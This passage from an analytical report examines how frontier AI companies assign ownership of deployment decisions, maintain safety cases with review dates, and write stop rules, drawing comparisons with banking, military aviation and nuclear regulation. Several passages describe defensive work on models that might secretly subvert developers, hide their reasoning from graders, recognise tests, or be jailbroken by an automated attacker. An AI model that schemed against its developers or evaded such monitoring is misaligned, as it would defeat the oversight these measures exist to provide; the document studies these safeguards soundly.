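Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the final decision on deployment to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. The framework is also subject to Microsoft's ordinary internal audit and board oversight. This oversight could be a real check, since large listed companies usually have experienced auditors, but it is general and includes no procedure for contesting a particular release.

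xAI's August 2025 framework has the opposite problem. It gives risks owners, who must work to reduce them, but it doesn't define how the company reaches a deployment decision or who oversees it. It also allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a benchmark has found. An owner at xAI could thus answer for a risk without having any right to refuse the release that creates it.

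### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

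The index recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the SAG. It reports that it is still unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership, and it calls for clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit there. It found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a deployment decision.

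These findings are more useful here than the grades. In "Governance and Accountability", Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators in that area cover whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. The indicator for risk governance is in another area, "Safety Frameworks", along with three on how companies identify, analyse and treat risks. A company could therefore improve its governance grade considerably without giving anyone new power to stop a release.

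The recommendation to OpenAI is also incomplete. If leadership could no longer override the SAG but still appointed its members every year, the group would have the final say without much independence. The change would do more if the board or the SSC appointed the members. Giving the decision to a group of advisers would also make it harder to say who was responsible for a bad decision.

### One owner or a committee?

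A single owner knows that they alone will have to explain the decision if the model causes harm, which should make them read the evidence more carefully. Members of a committee can each assume that someone else has checked the difficult part. A single owner can also act within the hour. But one person can misread a study, and in an AI company the person with enough authority to stop a release usually has a lot to gain from releasing the model. A committee can include people with different expertise and no stake in the launch.

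Britain tried holding senior bankers personally responsible after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016, regulators must approve the people who hold the most senior posts. Each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities, and each bank keeps a map showing who is responsible for what. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

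Reviews of the regime were fairly favourable. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run it, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, though firms have some reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. The other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found in 2019 that senior managers in banks had become clearer about their own accountability, but that firms often couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their business.

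Naming an owner can make someone accountable for a failure without preventing it, as happened at the bank TSB. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The bank's chief information officer was responsible for the outsourced work, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that the supplier was ready. The board didn't prevent the failure either. The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the episode for TSB, found that the directors had not asked some fairly obvious questions about the timetable.

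British military aviation made named individuals responsible for safety after a safety case failed. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft with a Ministry of Defence project team, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that probably destroyed the aircraft. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and each organisation had relied too much on the others.

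The head of the Nimrod project team held formal authority for the aircraft's airworthiness, but he gave the safety case too little of his own attention and left it to subordinates, one of whom lacked the necessary experience. The usual lesson, that too many people shared the responsibility, is therefore only partly right.

After the review, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the officers who run flying operations. It also introduced "duty holders" at three levels, from the commander close to the flying up to the head of the service. Each is personally responsible for the risk to life in the operations under their command, and remains responsible even when they delegate the work. Duty holders who can't reduce a risk to a tolerable level must refer it to the person above or stop the activity. Serious accidents are so rare that it is hard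 to measure how much this has helped, but the arrangement does address the fault Haddon-Cave found.

British banks kept their boards and committees, and the armed forces kept their senior councils, but both regimes added a named person inside the organisation and a regulator outside it that could check on that person. AI companies that appoint an RSO or a risk owner have added the named person but not the regulator. Nobody outside Anthropic has to approve its choice of RSO, and no regulator fines an RSO who failed to take reasonable steps.

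Companies can, on their own, separate the power to release from the power to stop. One named executive could own the decision to go ahead, while a safety officer and a board committee could each halt it. If the safety officer's halt lapsed after, say, two weeks unless the committee confirmed it, one person's mistake would cause only a short delay. A mistaken release could do far more harm, and the company couldn't always reverse it. Anthropic's rule that both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must sign comes close to this, provided the officer can refuse without losing the job.

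### Who checks for the board?

A committee that can stop a release needs to know when to do so, but directors get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed using internal auditors to give the board its own source of information. Internal auditors work for the company but are independent of senior management and report directly to the board. They would check whether the company's risk management works, give directors a more accurate view of the risks, and give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns. Schuett conceded that this might not be enough, but called it an obvious first step.

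Auditors could help catch failures like the one at Anthropic, where biological-weapons filters were left off for eleven months. They would only have needed to take the list of safeguards from the last report, choose a few platforms and check that the filters were running. Auditors would find it harder to judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, because few people can do that and most of them already work on the models.

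Another proposal is a permanent risk committee of the board. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed specialists on fifty practices, including this one, and the 51 who replied agreed on average with all fifty. OpenAI's SSC is the closest existing example. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give a board committee or another independent body the task of overseeing severe risks, and to appoint someone such as a chief audit executive to assure the board that the company's processes are adequate.

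The 2025 frameworks fell well short of this. According to the institute's comparison, Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention audits, Google DeepMind's mentioned them only as an example of a safeguard, and the audits at Anthropic and OpenAI mainly concerned security. Anthropic had also promised an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it kept its procedural commitments. Its current policy keeps that review, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and includes a regular internal one. The outside reviewers could establish that the chief executive and the RSO had both signed a Risk Report, but not whether they were right to sign it.

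## How does a safety claim get an owner and a review date?

Two executives approve an Anthropic Risk Report, but the report rests on many separate claims that go out of date at different times. A new jailbreak can quickly disprove a claim about a filter, while a claim about what the model knows of virology may hold until the next round of training. If the only signatures cover the whole document, no specific person is responsible for noticing when one claim fails. A company can avoid this by first separating the claims, then giving each important one its own owner and review date.

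### Breaking a conclusion into claims

A safety case is the usual tool for giving a safety claim an owner and a review date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, its safeguards, its users and the assumptions under which the case holds. The objective defines "safe enough". The arguments are a hierarchy of smaller claims that, if all true, show the objective is met. The evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the hierarchy.

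Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a present-day model in which a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody could measure a chance that small by testing, so the developer has to argue indirectly that the risk is below the threshold. The sketch uses an "inability argument", which holds that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. To support this, the developer lists dangerous abilities and shows that the model falls short of each one. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

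A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, so an inconclusive result like that of the forty-volunteer study would leave part of the case unsupported. The developer also has to justify its own framework. Even if it has shown that a model is below every capability threshold, it still needs to explain why models below those thresholds are safe enough to release.

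Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown safety by following design rules, which critics thought gave them little reason to look for dangers the rules had missed. Critics of safety cases argue that adequate ones are so hard to write and review that safety cases often give false assurance, as the Nimrod's did. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners think they do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent".

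Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, is about to try something similar at OpenAI. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an agreement of November 2026 under which Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo has split the question into four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
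- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends partly on the claim about detection. If the reasoning behind an attempt would be undetectable, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence, because a successful attempt might have left no trace. The owner of the internal-use claim therefore needs to know immediately when confidence in detection falls.

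### Keeping a safety case current

A developer can write an expiry condition into a safety case from the start. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and tools, and for additional training that uses up to 10% of the computing power of the model's main training run. Beyond these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case.

A review date doesn't help if the safety case stops being valid before then. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes checking claims continuously, with a method from the self-driving car industry. The developer gives a claim a safety performance indicator, which is a measurement with a limit beyond which the claim no longer holds. Software connects the indicator to the written argument. When a measurement passes its limit, the software marks the claim and the larger claims that depend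 on it, and people then decide how to revise the case. The first version of the argument still has to be right, because an indicator can only monitor a claim that somebody thought to make.

In the invented company, the misuse team could test its filter against a fresh set of attacks every week and set 95% as the minimum share it must stop. Suppose users discover a new jailbreak and the share stopped falls from 97% to 91%. The engineer would still block the prompt, but the drop below 95% would also flag the claim that the biological risk is acceptable, and the owner of that claim would have to respond.

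An indicator can't be more reliable than the data it receives. On the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters and logging were both off, an indicator that counted flagged conversations would have read zero, the best possible score. A sensible design would treat missing data as a failure, or send a known test attack through the system every day to confirm that the filter catches it.

### What OpenAI asks for before training continues

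On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards it for succeeding. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

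The technical guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, penalise models that exploit their test environment, track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels of this awareness that would block the run. Graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model that earns rewards for its reasoning could learn to hide the bad parts. Developers should also use versions of the model from the current run to attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments where models work. They should store records of the model's actions where nobody can alter them.

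IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology news site, says that under the guidelines the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review a training run, and each could veto it. The leaders in charge of the run would be responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

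This comes close to giving the safety case an owner. The owner would come from the team that wants the run to continue. That team knows the run best and can fix problems early, but a research leader whose bonus depends mostly on delivering a better model may accept a poor mark for safety. The vetoes of the other two therefore matter more. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would ideally extend the veto to the board and to technical staff, so that it doesn't rest with one level of management.

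OpenAI also proposes that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. An August version of this rule relied more on people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that teams were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary was false. The rule covered training and evaluations with tools for OpenAI's stronger models. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring system added 20% to the computing cost of the activities it monitored.

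The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that passes could still be deployed internally or externally on weaker evidence. Mowshowitz objects that a model's attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. He thinks the full list would leave developers far better off than today but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because a list of known risks can omit the one that matters. OpenAI says it is working on a framework to turn the guidelines into settled practice, and by November it was referring to "our safety cases" in describing its work with outside assessors.

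### One claim, written out in full

A record for a single claim can fit on a page. The example below comes from the invented company, but it concerns hacking because the result of the forty-volunteer biology study is hard to forecast. That result is the share of plans that pass, which can't keep doubling once it is above half. The company's security team measures the length of hacking task, in hours of an expert's work, that the model completes in half of its attempts, and this has more room to grow. All names, dates and results are invented.

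| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Model K cannot break into a well-defended company network unless an expert directs it |
| Scope | Every version of Model K, internal or public, with the company's standard tools and up to ten copies working together. A new model family needs its own record |
| Evidence | On 1 February 2027, a version without refusals completed half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. Two outside testers spent three weeks trying to get it through a mock company network and failed |
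| Assumptions | The danger begins at tasks of about 40 hours; updates and better tools double the model's ability no faster than every three months; nobody outside the company has the weights |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of product security, who can withdraw the claim without anyone's agreement |
| Deputy | David Osei, who takes over whenever Marsh is away for more than two days or leaves the company |
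| Review date | 1 August 2027 |
| Review triggers | A version that scores above 10 hours before 1 May, or above 20 hours before 1 August; new tools or permissions; a real break-in where Model K did the difficult work; suspected theft of the weights; a missed monthly test |
| If the date passes | The claim lapses on 2 August. No team may rely on it for a release, and new customers cannot use Model K to run code until Marsh or Osei signs a new record. Marsh may extend the date once, by up to 14 days, and must send the board her reasons |

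Each assumption has at least one trigger that would show it had failed. A break-in by Model K would suggest that the danger begins below 40 hours, and an unexpectedly high score would suggest that the model's ability is growing too fast. Writing the two fields together helps the company spot any assumption that has no trigger and that it therefore has no plan to check.

The claim's scope also needs care. A claim that covered only the public version would be easier to defend, but it wouldn't support decisions about internal use, where the model may have more permissions. If the claim covered every future model, Marsh would be vouching for systems that don't exist yet.

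Marsh decides whether others may rely on this claim when they decide whether to release Model K. If she withdraws it, they can still look for other grounds for release, such as stronger safeguards, but they have to put those grounds in writing and someone has to own them. She also needs a budget for testing, because an owner who has to ask the release team for testers' time will probably get it late. Naming a deputy helps because people change jobs and companies reorganise their teams, which can otherwise leave a claim without an owner just when somebody needs to act on it.

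The final field is probably the most important. If nothing happens when a review date passes, an overdue claim supports a release just as well as a current one, and the release team loses nothing by postponing the review. This record gives the people who want to keep relying on the claim a reason to get the review done. But if the whole product shut down on 2 August, Marsh would be under heavy pressure to renew the claim without looking closely. The record therefore restricts one feature for new customers and allows a short extension.

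### Working out the review date

The date in the record comes from a simple calculation, which is an illustration rather than any company's actual rule. Suppose a measured ability is now M and doubles every D months. After t months it will be M × 2^(t/D). It reaches the threshold T when t = D × log₂(T/M), where log₂(T/M) is the number of doublings still to go. If the company needs L months to test again and build new safeguards, the review is due within:

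**D × log₂(T/M) − L months**

Model K's measured ability is five hours and the threshold is 40 hours, so T/M is 8 and the model's ability must double three times to reach the threshold. The company thinks it needs three months to prepare.

| Doubling time | Threshold reached after | Review due within | Review due within, if the model is really twice as able as the test showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 9 months | 5 months |
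| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |

The record uses the shorter doubling time because overestimating it could leave the company no time to prepare new safeguards. If the company assumed four months and the true figure was three, the model would reach the threshold in month nine, just as the review fell due. The formula can also give zero or less. With one doubling left, a doubling time of three months and three months of preparation, the result is zero, so the company should start work immediately.

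The calculation assumes steady growth, but abilities sometimes jump. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. This ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, so the assessment calls it conceivable that a model's risk could change over a threefold increase or less. If a new training method suddenly quadrupled Model K's ability, it would use up two of the three remaining doublings. The model could then reach the threshold by 1 May, three months before the review. The jump should set off the triggers, but only if someone tests the new version promptly.

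Abilities can also combine. Suppose the danger depends on the product of two abilities: finding weaknesses in a network and staying hidden from its defenders. If each doubles every three months, their product doubles every six weeks. With the same eightfold margin, the review would be due within a month and a half instead of six months, even though neither ability looks alarming on its own.

Weak measurement may be the hardest problem to correct. Each factor of two by which a test underestimates the model puts the test's results one doubling time further behind. A test that the model has nearly mastered, like most of Anthropic's autonomy tests in February 2026, can't show growth.

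Anthropic's first policy included a similar safety margin, a sixfold buffer between its current models and a capability threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with more general requirements, because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. The same objection applies to the formula, since its inputs are all uncertain. But a company that declines to estimate them still has to choose how often to review, and that choice implies a guess about how fast the danger is growing. For example, a review every six months is safe for Model K if its ability doubles every three months, but too slow if it doubles every two months.

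### The calendars companies have adopted

The companies' own review schedules have mostly become looser. Early rules relied on effective compute, which measures the resources behind a model by counting both computing power and improvements in algorithms.

| Company | Early rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months (2023) | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks (2026) |
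| OpenAI | At least every twofold rise in effective compute (2023) | A decision every six months on whether to update the report on its most capable models (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A goal of every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance (2025) |

Anthropic lengthened the interval between reviews from three months to six in October 2024. It had found that the shorter interval forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. This is a fair point, since a rushed test can produce a reassuring but unreliable result. The risk of a longer interval depends on how fast models improve. An ability that doubles every three months can grow fourfold between six-monthly reviews, but only twofold between quarterly ones. A company could reduce this risk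 by running a short test every month and a thorough one every six months, as in the record for Model K.

Anthropic now reports on a schedule, and its two Risk Reports from February and August 2026 came about six months apart, at the slow end of the permitted range. The 30-day rule is meant to cover the gap for models that only Anthropic's staff use, but the 30 days begin when the company determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. If the company takes two months to determine this, it still has 30 days left. A deadline counted from the first day of internal use would be harder to delay.

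OpenAI's early plans were stricter on paper. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the framework's first draft, described a rule to test models each time effective compute doubled. In December 2023, The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions* reported that the preparedness team would also send the new safety advisory group a monthly report.

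Under its current Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model covered by European law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. More training, riskier uses or a serious incident could all undermine that case. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether the report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code of practice, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

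The last exception is practical because it avoids weeks of work on a report about a model that is about to be replaced, but it relies on a release plan that may change. If a six-monthly decision had fallen due in September 2026, the company could have skipped the update because it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a release it then cancelled. A safer rule would end the exemption if the release did not happen on schedule. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months and to publish the reasons for material changes within 30 days.

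Google DeepMind has moved furthest from fixed dates. Its later rule sets no interval for individual models and relies on triggers alone.

### What happened to the deadlines

In its October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late, and judged that this posed minimal risk. Three days in a three-month cycle hardly matter for safety, but the disclosure is useful as evidence that someone at the company was tracking the dates.

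Anthropic also removed a deadline before it fell due. The company groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter measures at higher numbers. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The policy's changelog shows that on 31 March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups, and promised to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic therefore didn't break the policy in force that May, but anyone who had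 relied on the 2023 promise would have expected ASL-4 to be defined by then.

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published dated goals for its safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with a log of changes. In its policy it promises to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't meet it. Anthropic (2026) hopes that public dates will act as a "forcing function", pushing departments that don't usually work together to finish shared projects. The log and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the old wording, make it possible to follow what happened to each:

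| Goal | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April, with two projects under way |
| Finish the first phase of a mock high-security research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; later "broadly achieved" |
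| Check training and models against Claude's Constitution, the document setting out how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug hunters can | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal is the best example of the system working. Anthropic specified in advance that its internal method had to find more substantial weaknesses than the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for jailbreaks. The company built an automated attacker and ran it on eight questions against three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The attacker beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounty programme had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the results itself, but outsiders at least know what it measured.

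The mock research environment is a more ambiguous case. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on a broader security upgrade, which it thought would do more for safety. It also said early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. The company announced the delay beforehand and gave a plausible reason. When it later declared the goal broadly achieved, it acknowledged that it had not focused on the matching physical security included in the original goal.

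Anthropic fell short on its goal for Claude's Constitution. It kept the public document up to date and tested models against it, but tested its own safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It ran a new check on a sample of training data, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. That may be a reasonable way to save staff time, although a check can be worth keeping for the rare case when other reviews fail. In July the company had also changed one of the goal's deadlines, though it describes the change as a clarification. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates, but the 90 days now start later, when it deploys a model trained on the new version.

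The same goal contained a review period without a date. The Responsible Scaling Officer could let staff use a new model before its alignment assessment was complete, as long as Anthropic finished the assessment and sought a second approval "within a reasonable period of time". Anthropic expected the officer to usually allow this. A record like Model K's would have specified a number of days and what would happen when they ran out.

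*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the Roadmap goals as non-binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that they are public goals rather than commitments. The criticism is accurate, and Anthropic says the same in its policy. Missing a goal doesn't automatically withdraw any safety claim or delay any model. The public log still has some value because it records the original dates, without which nobody outside the company could tell that a project was late.

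The remaining dates also need to fit Anthropic's own forecast. The company considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, and it expects to have met most of its Roadmap goals by then. Two of those goals, automated investigation of attacks and comprehensive monitoring of its internal AI development, are due on 1 January 2027. The broad security upgrade, for which the company postponed the mock research environment, is not due until 1 July.

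## Under what conditions have companies promised to halt deployment?

Missing a goal in Anthropic's Roadmap doesn't stop any model. Many companies have made stronger promises elsewhere: if a model becomes dangerous enough and they cannot make it safe, they will hold back its release or stop training it. How firmly such a stop rule binds a company depends on five parts:

- the trigger, which is the event or condition that sets the rule off
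- the standard of evidence, or how sure the company must be that the trigger has occurred
- the action that must follow
- who may waive the rule
- what permits a restart

If a rule omits one of these, whoever is in charge at the time has to supply it, probably with a release date approaching.

### How a nuclear plant handles a broken pump

American nuclear plants operate under technical specifications, which cover all five parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes model versions. Its *Standard Technical Specifications, Westinghouse Plants* has an entry for the emergency core cooling system, which pumps water into the reactor if a leak drains the normal supply. The plant has two separate sets of pumps and valves, called trains, and either can do the job alone. Both must be in working order whenever the reactor is running.

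If one train fails, the operators have 72 hours to restore it. If they miss that deadline, they must shut the reactor down within another 6 hours and cool it to a specified range within 12. If the plant can't deliver even one train's worth of water, the operators have only one hour to begin shutting down and seven hours in all to finish.

Operators test the equipment on a fixed schedule, and a train that fails its test counts as broken. If they forget a test, they get a limited grace period to do it. The 72-hour deadline no longer applies once the train works again. The plant's managers can't extend the deadline themselves because the specifications are part of the operating licence, so they have to ask the regulator for a change or temporary relief. In an emergency, a senior operator may approve a departure from the rules if public safety immediately requires it.

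A precise rule can still be flexible. Plants get 72 hours for repairs because the other train still works and an abrupt shutdown carries its own risks. The regulator also lets many plants calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days, based on the plant's condition.

A broken safeguard triggers the nuclear rule. AI companies mostly tie their stop rules to a model's abilities, which are much harder to measure than whether a pump runs, but they could write rules like the nuclear one for some of their safeguards. For example, Anthropic could have run a daily test attack on its biological-weapons filters and given engineers four hours to fix any filter that missed it before they had to take the model off that platform. Under this rule, the contractor platforms would have lost access on the first day.

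The comparison with nuclear reactors has limits. Engineers know from decades of accident analysis how much water a reactor core needs, but nobody has a comparable figure for the share of attacks a filter must stop. Filters also face attackers who keep looking for new ways to defeat them, while pumps do not. A reactor becomes safer in the hours after a shutdown as it gives off less heat, but halting a model doesn't make its weights harder to steal.

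### What the companies' rules require

In its December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for halting deployment. Magic, which builds coding models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had conditions only for halting development. The Canadian company Cohere had neither.

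METR's count is generous because it includes companies that don't clearly say when they would stop. NVIDIA's entry refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without indicating when a pause would be necessary. Google DeepMind describes when it would consider going ahead acceptable, but it introduces these circumstances with "for example", so the list doesn't clearly establish when the company has to stop.

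OpenAI may soon change its rules. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, includes a promise to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which Constantin reported as a rewrite. The April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still appears to be the newest. OpenAI judged Astra by it on 1 September, and the company's *Safety* news page listed no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update.

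The table below uses that text for OpenAI. For the other companies it uses the wording METR quoted in December 2025, which some of them may have revised since.

| Rule | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Required action | Who may waive it | What permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | A model reaches High in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity | "Holistic judgment" of tests and other evidence | No external deployment without sufficient safeguards; for cybersecurity, no large-scale internal deployment either | The chief executive or a designate, who may accept remaining risk | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
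| OpenAI, Critical level | A model reaches Critical in any tracked area | The same | "Halt further development" | The same | OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | The company's risk assessment "indicates" it | No external deployment without an adequate safety case; for AI research abilities, no large-scale internal deployment either | Nobody named | The "appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate |
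| Meta | High: a model gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophic scenario. Critical: it would "uniquely enable" one, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Meta's assessment; for a first pause at Critical, it is enough that the model "appears" to qualify | High: no release. Critical: stop development | No waiver mentioned; a leadership team decides on releases | Adequate mitigations, or a new analysis that puts the model at a lower level |
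| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Microsoft "identif[ies]" such a risk | Pause development and deployment | No waiver mentioned; executive officers decide on deployment | Mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk" |
| Amazon | A model meets a critical threshold, and safeguards can't "appropriately mitigate the risks" | Evaluations "reveal" it | No deployment | No waiver mentioned | Amazon has put "appropriate additional safeguards" in place |
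| xAI | A model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, or is dishonest at least half the time on a benchmark called MASK | The benchmark scores | No deployment, by implication | Nobody named | Scores below the limits |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced in February 2026) | A model needs safeguards that Anthropic can't put in place | Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold | Withdraw the model; if security was the problem, delete its weights and pause training of equally capable models | The chief executive and the RSO could approve interim measures with "the same level of assurance" | Anthropic meets the required standard |

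Most of these rules apply only if the model is dangerous and the company's safeguards are inadequate. Since the company judges its own safeguards, a company that is too confident in them will never trigger its own rule. Microsoft's rule depends entirely on that judgement. It is also the broadest, since it covers any risk Microsoft can't sufficiently mitigate, including risks nobody foresaw when Microsoft wrote it.

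xAI's limits leave little room for argument, but a precise limit can still be lax. A model that is dishonest in 49% of the MASK cases would pass. Magic chose a more useful trigger. It promised to halt development if its models passed certain benchmark scores before it had adequate tests for dangerous abilities. That rule takes effect when the company doesn't know how dangerous its model is, a situation most of the other rules don't address.

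Under Meta's framework, if a model appears to reach the Critical level, the company pauses development and looks for remaining barriers to a catastrophe, such as a laboratory step that the attackers still couldn't complete. If it finds one, it adds new scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again, which could allow development to restart. This makes sense when the original scenario was unrealistic. But people who want to resume training could keep adding barriers until the model no longer reaches the Critical level, and the framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the new scenarios.

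Anthropic's old rule was the hardest to waive, because any interim measure had to provide as much assurance as the safeguard it replaced. OpenAI's leadership has, in effect, a general power to waive that company's requirements.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also proposed a more measurable trigger, with shared capability thresholds based on perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reported the figures behind an earlier essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. On a fixed sample of the company's own code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will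 be.

A perplexity figure would be hard to dispute within one company, but comparing companies is harder because each uses different data. A more basic problem is that training after the initial stage can make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured at that stage. A rule based on perplexity alone could therefore miss the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August.

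### Release, internal use and training

Amazon's and xAI's rules cover only release, so a model could exceed their limits during training and continue to run inside the company indefinitely. G42 separates misuse from weight security more clearly than most companies. If it can't protect a model against misuse, it must restrict deployment, and if it can't protect the weights, it must pause further development. This distinction follows METR's reasoning from 2023.

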